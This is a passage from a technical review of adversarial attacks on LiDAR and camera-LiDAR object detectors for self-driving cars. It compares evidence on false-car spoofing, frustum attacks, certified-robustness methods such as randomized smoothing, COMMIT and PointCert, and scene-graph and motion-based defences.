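Engineers train detectors to draw a complete box around a car even when only part of it is visible. According to the team's explanation, the network learns to judge that part in isolation, because convolutions mainly combine points that are close together and a hidden car can be many metres from the object that hides it.

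The scans contained evidence that the cars were fake. Sun and colleagues calculated the share of each box that laser pulses had passed through, the measure on which CARLO is based. The ranges for real and fake cars did not overlap, even after the team allowed for inaccurate boxes, so a handwritten rule could tell them apart using the same scans in which the networks had mistaken fake cars for real ones.

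Training alone did not teach the networks to tell false cars from real ones. The team added two false cars to each training scan, in places where nothing could have hidden a real one. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN. Average precision on the hardest real cars, which include the heavily hidden ones, dropped by more than 10%. One would expect this if the networks classify fragments in isolation, because the same fragment is labeled a car in one training example and not a car in another.

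Changing the layout of the data worked much better. In the front view, a hidden car and the object hiding it appear next to each other. The team first rebuilt two existing designs that combine this view with a 3D or overhead one, and found them as vulnerable as plain PointPillars. Setting the front-view features to zero hardly changed accuracy, so the networks were barely using them. SVF, the team's own design, forces the detector to use the front view. One network first scores how likely each point in that view is to belong to a vehicle, and the detector then receives those scores along with the 3D points. The average attack success rate fell from about 80% to 2.3%, though PointPillars lost 2.75 points of average precision on moderately difficult cars.

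In this attack, the networks failed to use evidence they already had. Pattern matching itself cannot be the cause, because SVF is also a network trained on examples. The usual designs and training did little to make the other networks learn the right pattern.

Sun and colleagues acknowledged that their result is limited to an attacker who can add at most 200 points. If an attacker could add around 1,500 in a realistic arrangement, they thought there was "arguably no way" to tell false points from real ones at the level of the model. In the 2022 study, SVF also failed to stop most of the frustum attacks, which place false points in line with a real car.

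### Free space and shadows

A LiDAR pulse that returns from 30 metres away also shows that the space between the sensor and that point is empty. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019), in *What You See is What You Get*, argue that detectors lose this information when they treat a scan as only a collection of points. Software can recover it by tracing a line from the sensor to each point, marking the space along the line as free and the space beyond the point as unknown.

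Hu and colleagues gave PointPillars this map of free and unknown space as an additional input. On the nuScenes test set, its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 30.5 to 35.0. Only part of that gain came from the map. In a validation-set comparison that changed little else, the score rose from 31.5 to 33.5. With the full method, the score rose by 4.9 points for cars less than 40% visible and by 2.0 points for cars more than 80% visible, which fits the idea that the detector had lacked information about which objects block others from view. The study did not test the detector against attacks.

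Hu and colleagues also offer evidence on the copy-and-paste training that Zhang and colleagues suspect of making detectors accept false cars. They show a trailer pasted behind a wall that should have hidden it. When they removed the parts of the scene that blocked the pasted objects, the score rose from 27.5 to 30.6 for trailers and from 51.1 to 53.0 for buses.

Detectors do respond to hidden space. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues attacked detectors through LiDAR shadows, the empty regions behind objects. They found that shadows influence detection even though they never appear in the output, and that artificial shadows could cause errors. A detector can evidently learn that shadows and objects tend to occur together, which is the kind of statistical association Hallyburton and Pajic have in mind, without learning that a solid object must cast a shadow.

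### Evidence from the camera and from earlier scans

A detector that receives several kinds of data has more chances to reject a false object. But in the ATLAS benchmark, the fusion detector LoGoNet accepted false cars that had no match in its camera image, so missing data cannot explain those errors.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how detectors use earlier scans. One version of CenterPoint combines the latest four. When a simulated attack removed a car's points from only the newest scan, the detector missed the car about 47% of the time, although the three older scans still showed it. With all four scans under attack, it missed the car about 90% of the time. As soon as one clean scan arrived, the figure dropped to about 15%, even though the other three were still corrupted. Giving the newest scan the most weight makes sense in traffic, where old positions soon become wrong, but it also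 means that one corrupted scan can override three clean ones.

Across the nine detectors in the benchmark, those that coped best with missing points tended to accept the most false cars (R² = 0.87). Sun and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in individual networks, which became easier to fool as training made them more accurate.

This pattern doesn't settle the dispute. A detector that can recognise a car from a few points is also more likely to mistake a few false points for a car. That trade-off is unavoidable if real and false fragments look alike in the data, but if they differ, a better detector could avoid it, and the correlation would only mean that current detectors don't.

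### How much of an object a detector uses

A network may also use only part of the evidence for an object that is really there. You et al. studied this in the detectors PointPillars and SECOND. Their method moves an object's points in small steps from a reference position to their real one and adds up how strongly the detector's output responds to each point. They combined the results from thousands of scenes into one map per object class. For cars, the most influential areas lay mostly along the edges. PointPillars depended especially on one corner, and SECOND on an L-shaped area along two sides.

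They then used the maps to choose which one-degree slices of the LiDAR's view to attack. This is the other "frustum attack", which hides a real object instead of adding a false one. On nuScenes, attacking the 20 most influential slices hid 96.55% of nearby cars. Attacking slices at the centre of the car hid 78.29% when the team shifted the points and 73.47% when they removed them. On KITTI, attacking slices chosen with a PointPillars map hid 94.84% of cars from SECOND, so the two detectors seem to depend on similar areas.

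Another of the study's comparisons is less convincing. On KITTI, PointPillars found no cars once the attack had altered 30 well-chosen slices, whereas random choice required all 50 slices in the region. But the region was one and a half times the size of the car's box, so roughly a third of the slices may have contained no part of the car, and 30 good choices could have covered most of it. Similarly, the attack hid 97% of pedestrians with three slices, but a person half a metre wide at 10 metres covers only about three degrees, so three slices could have covered most of the person.

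*OBJVanish* (2025) offers a cleaner test, because most of the body stays in view. In simulations with six LiDAR detectors, hiding a pedestrian's feet defeated detection 78.1% of the time on average, and hiding the head 52.3%. The paper suggests that the feet matter because they show where the body meets the ground. In traffic, kerbs and low walls commonly hide people's feet, and the remaining points still have the shape of a person.

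Both studies support the view that detectors rely too heavily on a few cues. They provide less evidence about false cars, because a detector that needs particular points to recognise a car might reject a false one that lacks them.

### Errors that a better network would share

In other cases, the points themselves contain no sign that anything is wrong. *MirrorGuard* (2026) deals with reflective boards that make a LiDAR record objects where there are none. The pulses and echoes are genuine, but the board redirects the light, and the coordinates of a reflected point do not reveal its path. The defence therefore relies on the scene around the phantom object. It covers cases in which the board looks flat and brighter than its surroundings, and the phantom stays at a limited depth behind it for several scans.

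Glass causes the same kind of error without an attacker. *Ghost-FWL* (2026) used a full-waveform LiDAR, which records the whole returning light signal instead of reducing it to points. With ordinary processing, the PV-RCNN detector reported 67.9% of the ghost reflections as pedestrians. After software used the fuller signal to remove ghost points, the same detector, unchanged, reported 1.34%. The test set was small, with 102 frames, and nobody was trying to defeat the filter.

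The calculation that moved objects more than 40 metres also belongs here, although Hallyburton and Pajic present it as a consequence of how networks work. They assume an attacker who can edit the position, size and orientation of a detected box. The optimisation works only on boxes, and no network processes any altered data, so it tests the rule that pairs LiDAR boxes with camera boxes by their overlap in the image. The volume limit is also loose. A car's box has a volume of about 12 cubic metres, so a limit based on a semi-truck's volume would let the box grow twelvefold, and the formula leaves out the limits on individual dimensions that the paper recommends.

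A perfect detector would not help a system that matched boxes this way, and a better sensor would not help if the software still discarded everything in the image except the box. The tracking system in the 2022 study had another weakness outside the neural network, since a conventional Kalman filter also accepted the false track.

The example from Hallyburton and colleagues, in which Frustum-PointNet reported a false car from 20 false points and missed a real one with 238 points, is harder to classify because it contains two errors. Missing the real car was clearly avoidable, since its points were still in the scan, though the limit of one 3D box per camera box contributed to the error. Reporting the false car may be easier to justify, because a car partly hidden behind another is an ordinary sight and could easily return only 20 points. But these 20 points formed a random cluster, and it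 is unknown whether that cluster differed measurably from the points of a real half-hidden car.

### Shortcut learning and texture bias

The broader claim that networks only match patterns has a longer history in image recognition. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when a familiar coincidence, such as cows on grass, disappears. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) made pictures with the outline of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When people named one of the two things, they chose the one matching the outline about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

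The same network chose the shape about 81% of the time after training on images repainted in the styles of different artists, which made texture a poor guide to the label. Its earlier bias toward texture had come largely from the training data. Scale also helped, and a vision model with 22 billion parameters, which Google researchers described in 2023, reached 87%.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) questioned the original diagnosis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, because forcing a network to choose between two cues does not measure how much it needs either. They suppressed one cue at a time and found that the networks relied mostly on local shape, and that newer designs and training methods reduced this reliance.

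Large vision-language models can have a different problem, which is closer to ignoring evidence they already have. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on images of familiar things with a detail changed, such as a three-stripe sports logo with a fourth stripe. The models counted correctly only about 17% of the time on average, and tended to give the usual number even though the extra stripe was in plain view. Those models are now more than a year old, and counting stripes is very different from locating cars. Waymo's complaint in 2026 that such models lack spatial awareness on their own is more directly relevant to driving.

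This research supports a narrower claim than Hallyburton and Pajic make. Networks often rely on whichever cue was enough during training, and even larger networks can ignore other evidence in their input. But the cue they rely on has changed with the data, the design and the size of the model, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. LiDAR points also have no photographic texture, so none of these percentages applies to a LiDAR detector.

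### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the software and the sensors separately. Researchers would start with recordings of the same scenes with and without a false car. The false cars would range from loose clusters to complete copies, some on open road and some in line with a real car.

In the first half, the sensor data would stay fixed. A second network, trained only to decide whether a recording contains a false object, would receive the same input as the detector. Suppose it flagged 60% of the attacked recordings and 5% of the clean ones, when tested on kinds of attack absent from its training. The input would then have contained evidence of the attacks, and a detector that accepted most of the false cars would have ignored it. If the second network failed, the result would be less conclusive, because a better network might still find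 such evidence. Only a mathematical argument that attacked and clean data have the same distribution, like those in the control literature, can rule that out.

The second half would keep the detector's design fixed and improve the measurements, for example by adding distances from stereo cameras or a radar. The detector would need retraining to use them, so a control version should get the same retraining without the new measurements. If only the version with the new measurements began to reject false cars, the problem was inadequate sensing, but if the control improved just as much, the problem was the original training.

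Sun and colleagues did the first half of this test for sparse cars on open road and found that the detectors had ignored a clue. *Ghost-FWL* did something like the second half for reflections, and better measurements removed nearly all the errors. The dispute centres on a loose cluster of points behind a real car, and no one appears to have tested whether a separate classifier can tell such clusters from real cars that are half hidden. If it can, the 20-point attack succeeds largely because the networks ignore evidence they already have.

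## Whether guarantees can cover an object that is added or moved

Hallyburton and Pajic extend their argument to certified robustness, a proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every attack in a defined set. They argue that equivariance makes such proofs ineffective against moved or copied objects. Certificates for moving cars and for added points already existed by then, so the claim can be checked against published results.

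### How random noise produces a guarantee

Many of these certificates use randomized smoothing, which *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) applies to an ordinary image classifier. The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to every pixel of each copy, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

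An attacker who changes the image also shifts the whole collection of noisy copies. If the change is small compared with the noise, the old and new collections overlap heavily. The classifier gives the same answer on any copy that could have come from either, so the share labelled "car" cannot fall far. Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst case for any classifier and proved that no change with an L2 size below R can alter the most common label, where

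R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the share of noisy copies that receive the top label and p₂ is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The proof assumes nothing about the network's design, so it applies to large networks. Software can only estimate the two shares from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of images against changes with an L2 size below 0.5, and for 12% against changes below 3. The noise also reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images, to 67% in the first case and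 44% in the second.

These limits are tiny compared with the change made by moving an object. Shifting a car's 100 LiDAR points by five metres is a change with an L2 size of 50 metres. With noise of half a metre, certifying a change that large would require Φ⁻¹(p₁) to be about 100, and no practical number of noisy copies could show that p₁ was so close to 1. Better mathematics would not help much, because Cohen and colleagues proved that R is the largest possible limit if the two shares are all we know about the classifier.

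A majority vote does not work for the numbers in a detector's output, such as the positions of a box's edges. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore takes the median of the outputs over the noisy copies, because a few extreme outputs can move the average a long way. If the attacker's change is half of σ, the median under attack must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the noisy outputs without an attack, since Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 and Φ(0.5) = 0.69. Suppose those percentiles for a box's left edge are 410 and 418 pixels. No attack of that size can then move the median edge outside this range. With a range for each of the four edges, software can compute the IoU for all 16 combinations of extremes and keep the lowest.

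### COMMIT's guarantees for a car that turns or moves

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies median smoothing to camera-LiDAR fusion. The attacker can either turn the car ahead by up to 30° left or right, or place it anywhere from 10 to 15 metres away.

Pixel values and LiDAR coordinates have different scales, so COMMIT allows a different amount of noise for each sensor. Moving a car also changes far too much data for smoothing to cover in one step. COMMIT deals with this by laying a grid over the parameter, for example one angle every 0.1°, and obtaining an image and a point cloud for each grid value. The noise then only has to cover the small differences between neighbouring values. Let Mx be the largest L2 difference between the image at any parameter value and the image at the nearest grid value, and let Mp be the same for the point cloud. The percentile that gives a safe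 lower limit is

q = Φ(−√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²))

where σx and σp are the noise levels for the two sensors. If Mx is 0.3 times σx and Mp is 0.4 times σp, the square root is 0.5 and q is again the 31st percentile.

COMMIT finds this percentile of the detector's confidence at every grid value and keeps the lowest result, which is a lower limit for the whole range, including between grid points. The same method gives upper and lower limits for each of the seven numbers that describe a 3D box. From these limits, COMMIT calculates the smallest volume the box could share with the true box and the largest volume the two could cover together. Dividing the first by the second gives a lower limit on the IoU. The proof assumes that the greatest change within a very small step occurs at the ends of the step, which Huang and colleagues checked by measurement.

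They found no existing benchmark for such guarantees, so they built one in the CARLA simulator. It contains 62 scenarios for rotation and 62 for shifting, set at 15 places in one simulated town, with cars of three colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians. Each rotation scenario required about 600,000 noisy inputs. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence. The table shows the share of scenarios in which COMMIT could guarantee a detection with a confidence score above 0.8, or a box with an IoU above 0.5, over the full range of rotation or shifting.

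| Detector | Sensors | Detection, turning up to 30° | Box, turning up to 30° | Detection, 10 to 15 m | Box, 10 to 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.81% | 0% | 27.42% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.00% | 53.23% | 61.29% | 48.39% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only CLOCs had any guarantee for the box over the full range. For rotations of up to 10°, its figures were much better, at 88.71% for detection and 100% for the box. The benefit of a second sensor depended on the fusion design. FocalsConv was guaranteed to detect a car however much it turned, but in tests with rotations of 15° or more, every scenario had an angle that brought its IoU below 0.5. A guarantee of detection alone therefore gives little protection against an attacker who wants the car reported in the wrong place.

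Huang and colleagues counted guarantees of detection and guarantees of an accurate box separately. The CLOCs figures for rotation correspond to 31 and 33 of the 62 scenarios, so anywhere from 2 to 31 scenarios could have both guarantees. For rotations of up to 20°, COMMIT guaranteed detection by SECOND in no scenario but an accurate box in every one, so the detector was still finding the car but with low confidence.

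COMMIT needs an image and a point cloud for every grid value. A simulator can supply these, but a vehicle on the road can capture only the scene in front of it. COMMIT is therefore a way to test a detector before deployment, and its guarantees apply to the scenarios tested.

### A car that moves in only one sensor's data

In COMMIT's threat model, the real car moves, both sensors record the movement, and the correct answer changes with it. A detector passes by following the car, so equivariance is an advantage here.

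The frustum attack changes the LiDAR data but not the image or the correct answer. To withstand the attack, a detector would have to keep reporting the car's original position while the car's LiDAR points appeared somewhere else.

COMMIT's formulas could describe this attack. They use separate functions for the changes to the image and the point cloud, and Huang and colleagues say that the framework extends to any change that a parameter fully determines. If the image function leaves the image unaltered, Mx is zero and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. But the calculation begins by running the detector at every grid value. If the LiDAR points cause the detector to place its box 20 metres from the object's true position, that box no longer overlaps the true one, and the guaranteed IoU is zero.

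Smoothing cannot fix such a detector, because the displacement is many times larger than the noise. A detector might withstand large displacements if it used the car's apparent size in the image to reject the LiDAR's distance, and COMMIT could then certify it. Huang and colleagues tested only changes that affect both sensors.

### Certificates that count points

Hallyburton and colleagues describe the frustum attack as spoofing with "tens of points". Some certificates cover changes to a limited number of points, wherever those points are placed, which is close to an L0 limit. Liu and colleagues explain that Gaussian noise cannot provide such a certificate when points are added or removed, because the proof requires the input to stay the same length. Their PointGuard defence instead takes votes on random subsets of the points.

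Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, removed the randomness. A fixed calculation on each point's coordinates assigns it to one of 400 groups. The classifier labels every group separately and the most common label wins. An added or removed point affects one group, so it can change at most one vote. A modified point can change two, because it may leave one group and join another. Apart from ties, the number of altered points that the vote can withstand is

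t = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2τ

rounded down, where τ is 1 for added or removed points and 2 for modified ones. Suppose 261 groups receive the label "car" and 100 receive "van". Eighty added points could turn at most 80 votes from "car" to "van", which would leave "car" ahead by 181 to 180. If the attacker modifies existing points, the limit is 40.

On ModelNet40, PointCert guaranteed the correct label for 79% of objects against any 50 altered points. PointGuard guaranteed none when tuned to a similar accuracy on unaltered objects. PointGuard's certificates also have a small chance of being wrong. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 and a LiDAR makes ten scans a second, a tracked object could receive a wrong certificate every 100 seconds on average. PointCert's certificates are always correct, but labelling one object took up to 0.51 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h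 travels about 7 metres.

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sets a separate limit on how much of each sensor's data an attacker can alter. It randomly samples each sensor's data independently, and its certificate covers every attack that alters at most r₁ elements of one sensor's data and r₂ of the other's. If r₁ is the camera's limit, setting it to zero describes an attacker who can alter only the LiDAR data.

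Wang and colleagues tested the method on KITTI recordings with a network that labels each pixel as road or not road. Each sample kept 9,000 pixels of the colour image and 1,000 of the 465,750 pixels in the matching depth image. If an attacker altered 20 depth pixels and left the colour image alone, about 96% of the samples would contain none of the altered pixels. By the paper's formula, any pixel labelled "road" in at least 55% of all possible samples would then keep its label. The required share is higher in practice because the software estimates it from only 100 samples. They also found that it helps to sample less from the sensor the attacker can alter more. All their experiments let the attacker alter both sensors.

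The smallest successful frustum attacks typically averaged fewer than 20 points, and PointCert covers 50. An analysis based on something close to an Lp norm can therefore include attacks of this size, so Hallyburton and Pajic's criticism of such analyses is too broad.

However, comparing 20 with 50 makes the certificates look stronger than they are. The ModelNet40 objects had 10,000 points each, so 50 points were 0.5% of the object. In the example from the 2022 study, the attacker added 20 points near a car that had returned 238, which is about 8%. For PointCert's vote to withstand 20 added points, at least 40 groups would have to agree. Dividing 238 points among 40 groups leaves about six in each, so the classifier would have to recognise a car from about six points nearly every time.

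PointGuard and PointCert also label a single object already separated from its surroundings. A detector has to find the objects first, and false points several metres behind a car might never be included in the car's point cloud. The certificate for the car's label would then remain valid even if the detector reported a second car behind it. MMCert's road test does not cover this kind of false detection either.

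Moving a whole car changes all 238 points, far more than any of these limits allows. Hallyburton and Pajic are right that the certificates offer no protection in that case, but the limit on the number of points is enough to put the attack outside the certificates' coverage, even for a network that is not equivariant.

### Guarantees that make a model too insensitive

Raising the limits has a drawback, because a model can also fail by not responding to a change that matters. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, using an image classifier they built that can run backwards. Only part of its final output determines the label. They combined that part from one image with the rest from another, then ran the network in reverse. The new image looked like the second one, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities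 for all 1,000 classes as the first. ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards, failed in much the same way.

They call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The right answer changes but the model's answer does not, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They attribute the problem partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a correct label but not the use of all the evidence for it.

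A follow-up paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), connects this to Lp guarantees. In the extreme case, a classifier that returns the same label for every input is perfectly robust, because no attack can change its answer, but it is useless. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or fully white. This removes most small changes, but it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4.

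Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned this into a general argument in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For any input, consider the smallest change that alters its correct label. If a guarantee covers only changes smaller than this, the model may still misclassify inputs after larger changes that leave the correct label the same. If the guarantee covers larger changes too, the model must give the old label to an input whose correct label has changed. A single limit could avoid both errors only if the distance measure always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly.

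The researchers tested the second error on handwritten digits. An algorithm altered 100 images to resemble other digits while changing no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of the researchers edited 50 more by hand. Forty people then labelled digits from a mix of altered and unaltered images. For 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-edited ones, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

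The team ran the automated and hand-edited images through a model proven to be at least 87% accurate under the same limit. The model agreed with the people on 63% of the automated images and 12% of the hand-edited ones. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label, which people no longer thought was right.

An altered image can look like another digit to a person without matching any digit in the collection. Goodfellow had earlier found that different digits in the collection were at least 0.76 apart, which made a limit of 0.4 seem safe but did not show that it was.

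Models trained for robustness did worse than an ordinary network on images that people had relabelled. In an attack that limited the number of altered pixels, the ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time and the robust models between 27% and 58%. Models trained against larger changes disagreed with people more often. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training images helped, but models trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network. The human study covered only handwritten digits, where models were already robust to unusually large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same problem in other image tasks as models became more robust.

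### Real objects inside the guaranteed set

In LiDAR data, a guarantee against altered points can conflict with detecting real objects. Suppose a detector were guaranteed not to report a car on an empty road even if an attacker altered any 20 points. A distant real car might return only 20 points, in place of 20 returns from the road behind it. That scan differs from the empty road's by 20 points, so the guarantee would force the detector to miss the car. A 200-point guarantee would make it miss much closer cars too. Yet the guarantee must cover more points as attackers improve. For ATLAS, Zhang and colleagues chose the number of added and removed points to match what emerging spoofing hardware can do.

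Describing the attacker more precisely can remove some of this conflict. If the attacker can add points but not remove any, the LiDAR data still contains returns from the road behind the false car, which a real car would have blocked. A guarantee that covered only added points could then protect against the false car without making the network miss a real one. This works only if the LiDAR records the false return alongside the genuine one, not in place of it.

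A certificate is possible in principle whenever the attacked data differ from anything a real scene would produce. Examples are a car that casts no LiDAR shadow and a car whose LiDAR distance is far outside the range that its size in the image allows. Loose clusters of LiDAR points behind a real car would also qualify if they turn out to differ measurably from half-hidden vehicles. In each case, someone must first build a detector that uses the difference, and a certificate could then establish how reliable the detector is.

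No certificate can cover an attack that reproduces the data of a real scene. If an attacker moves a car's LiDAR points from 40 to 43 metres and the rest of the data fits both distances, the detector must give the same answer as it would for a real car at 43 metres. A detector that locates the real car correctly will therefore place the attacked car 3 metres too far away.

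## Whether reasoning about relations between objects detects the attack

False LiDAR points in line with a real car match the car's direction in the camera image, but the LiDAR data and the image can still differ on which of two objects is nearer. Hallyburton and Pajic designed their scene-graph architecture to use such differences, and they tried its central step, comparing the relations between objects in camera and LiDAR data, in a small feasibility study.

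### A van moved away from the camera

The study describes in detail one scene from the driving simulator CARLA, with a nearby car, a van and a bicycle at medium distance, and a truck farther away. Hallyburton and Pajic gave the camera image to a vision-language model and used a one-sentence prompt to ask it for a scene graph. The model returned a list of subject-relation-object triplets. The researchers built the LiDAR graph by applying the handwritten rules to a detector's 3D boxes. On the unaltered data, the two graphs agreed.

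Hallyburton and Pajic then moved the van farther away in the LiDAR data. Its new box still matched the camera's box in the image, but its relation to the truck now contradicted the camera graph, which exposed the attack. The paper's appendix adds two scenes from nuScenes, a dataset of real recordings. The attacker moved a pedestrian in one scene and a van in the other, and the comparison exposed both attacks.

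Three successes in three scenes are weak evidence. A method that detected only 37% of attacks would succeed in all three of three randomly chosen scenes about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The evidence is weaker still because Hallyburton and Pajic picked their scenes as illustrations. They analysed other scenes too but give no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because nearly all driving happens without an attacker. Ten objects form 45 pairs. If the camera graph had the wrong relation for 2% of pairs, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the errors were independent, a clean scene with ten objects would produce at least one mismatch 60% of the time. With four objects, as in the CARLA scene, the figure would be 11%. Software could ignore isolated mismatches, but then it would have missed the van, which a mismatch in a single pair exposed. Hallyburton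 and Pajic acknowledge that noisy data can make graphs uncertain or incomplete and lead to wrong conclusions, and they want later versions to reason with probabilities.

They also describe theirs as the first single-vehicle method shown to detect such attacks. That is hard to reconcile with the same laboratory's 2023 study of compromised LiDARs, in which Hallyburton and colleagues reported that the defence using 3D positions estimated from a single image kept safety-critical incidents below 5% across all the attacks they tested. The 2025 trial may be the first to detect the attack through relations between objects, but far more evidence supports the earlier defence.

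### Order and distance

Like occlusion, a relation such as "in front of" gives only the order of two objects. Suppose a van is 20 metres away and a truck is 40 metres away. The order changes if the LiDAR data puts the van at 50 metres, but not if it puts the van at 35 metres, which is still an error of 15 metres. A check of order therefore works only when another object lies between the true and false positions. On a road with a single car ahead, there is no other object to compare it with.

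The rules also include "close to" and "far from", which could reveal some of the remaining cases. But a rule for LiDAR boxes can define "close" as a number of metres, while a vision-language model describing a photograph has no such number, so the two graphs could disagree about an ordinary scene.

Estimating distance from the image avoids this problem for familiar objects. Relations between objects are more useful when the software doesn't know an object's real size, or when a slope or a dipping bonnet makes the distance estimate inaccurate. It would be reasonable to add them to a distance check, but they would not replace it well.

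### Larger tests of graph-based reasoning

The largest test of this kind of reasoning, *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024), concerns a different attack, in which someone makes a camera detector mislabel an object by attaching a printed patch to it, mounting a screen on it or projecting a pattern onto it. The software estimates each object's 3D size, surface texture, behaviour and interactions with other objects. It combines these in a conditional random field, a statistical model that chooses the labels of all the objects together, with objects as nodes and interactions as edges. If the resulting label differs from the detector's, the software raises an alarm.

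Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on almost 54,000 short object sequences from nuScenes, KITTI and CARLA, and in 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3. On the three datasets, it detected more than 99% of the wrong labels and took 37 milliseconds on average. It incorrectly flagged about 5% of correct labels on nuScenes and CARLA, and none on KITTI. If errors were independent, a 5% rate would produce at least one false alarm in 40% of scenes with ten objects. Most of the mistakes confused cars with trucks, and Yu and colleagues argue that a vehicle would react to either in much the same way.

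An earlier defence, PercepGuard, checks an object's label using only the movement of its 2D bounding box. In the same study it detected 95.9% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 23.3% of correct labels, so combining several kinds of evidence evidently helped.

Relations between objects contributed less than the other evidence. The full system recovered the correct label in 98.3% of cases. The table shows the results after Yu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence and retrained the software.

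| Evidence removed | Correct label recovered |
|---|---|
| 3D size | 70.2% |
| Behaviour over time | 83.3% |
| Surface texture | 87.0% |
| Interactions with other objects | 88.6% |

Interactions still made a difference of almost ten percentage points. But these results concern what an object is, whereas a frustum attack leaves the van labelled as a van and changes where it appears to be. Yu and colleagues also ran PhySense with 3D boxes from Apollo's LiDAR detector. Its accuracy was 85.6% even on unattacked point clouds, because the detector sometimes missed objects. Hallyburton and Pajic's LiDAR graph also depends on a detector, since its rules can only relate objects that the detector has found.

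*A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the scene-graph proposal in method, but its setting is augmented reality. Augmented reality draws virtual objects over a person's view of the real world, and an attacker could use it to hide an exit sign or add a false hazard symbol. The paper's system, CADAR, uses a vision-language model to turn each video frame into a graph of objects and relations, then follows the objects from frame to frame. It flags an object if its appearance or description differs too much from earlier frames, an important object if it goes missing for two frames in a row, and a new object if the model has rated it as implausible in that scene.

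The test for new objects would be of little use against LiDAR spoofing, because a spoofed car on a road is plausible. The other tests need clean earlier frames for comparison. When Chen and colleagues cut these reference frames from 11 to 3, accuracy on altered text fell from about 80% to about 55%.

On 160 short videos, CADAR's overall accuracy was 80.1%, compared with 69.4% for Google's Gemini 2.5, a general vision-language model that judged the videos directly. Chen and colleagues scored CADAR on individual frames and Gemini on whole videos, so the figures are not directly comparable. Gemini scored higher on added objects, the kind of attack most like a false car, with 90.5% to CADAR's 82.1%. Chen and colleagues report no separate false-alarm rate. Their follow-up experiments varied the reference frames and a step that smooths out errors in the model's output, but did not remove the relations,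 so it is unclear how much the relations helped.

*Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026), from the EU-funded research project GuardAI, describes a simpler approach that compares the results of two tasks run on the same image. A detector draws a box and labels it "car", while a segmentation network labels every pixel. If most of the pixels in the box have a different label, the software counts the detection as inconsistent. Attacks on the image often reduced this consistency sharply while ordinary accuracy stayed fairly high, though the report gives no figures. The check uses no relations between objects, and it would not detect a frustum attack, which leaves the image unaltered, because both tasks would still correctly find a car there.

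### Checks based on time and motion

Hallyburton and Pajic leave comparing scene graphs over time to future work. Other researchers have already built defences that don't use graphs, based on the idea that real objects move continuously.

*ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compares LiDAR points directly across scans. The software estimates how points moved in earlier scans and predicts where they should be in the next one. It then overlays the prediction on the new scan and groups nearby points into clusters. If a cluster contains no predicted points, the software treats it as a possible false object because it doesn't match anything in the earlier scans.

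On nuScenes recordings with false cars, cyclists and pedestrians, ADoPT detected more than 85% of the attacks and raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of clean scans. On the same recordings, CARLO, which checks for laser pulses passing through an object, did no better than guessing, flagging 48% of the scans with a dense false car and 47% of the clean ones. 3D-TC2 compares each object's predicted motion with the detector's boxes. With PointPillars as the detector, it caught 98.6% of the dense false cars but only 56.9% of the false pedestrians. Cho and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on boxes, which are often inaccurate for small objects. The rules that build a LiDAR scene graph also rely on boxes.

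ADoPT's false-alarm rate is still too high for a vehicle to brake at every alarm. At ten scans a second, a 10% rate would mean one false alarm a second on average, and even 1% would mean one every ten seconds. The software also has to distinguish a false car from a real one that comes out from behind a lorry, which has no history in earlier scans either. The attacks in the evaluation added false objects without trying to match a camera image, so the results do not show how ADoPT would perform against the frustum attack. Once a false object has appeared in several scans, it too has a history, and the false cars in the 2022 tracking scenes moved smoothly for one or two seconds.

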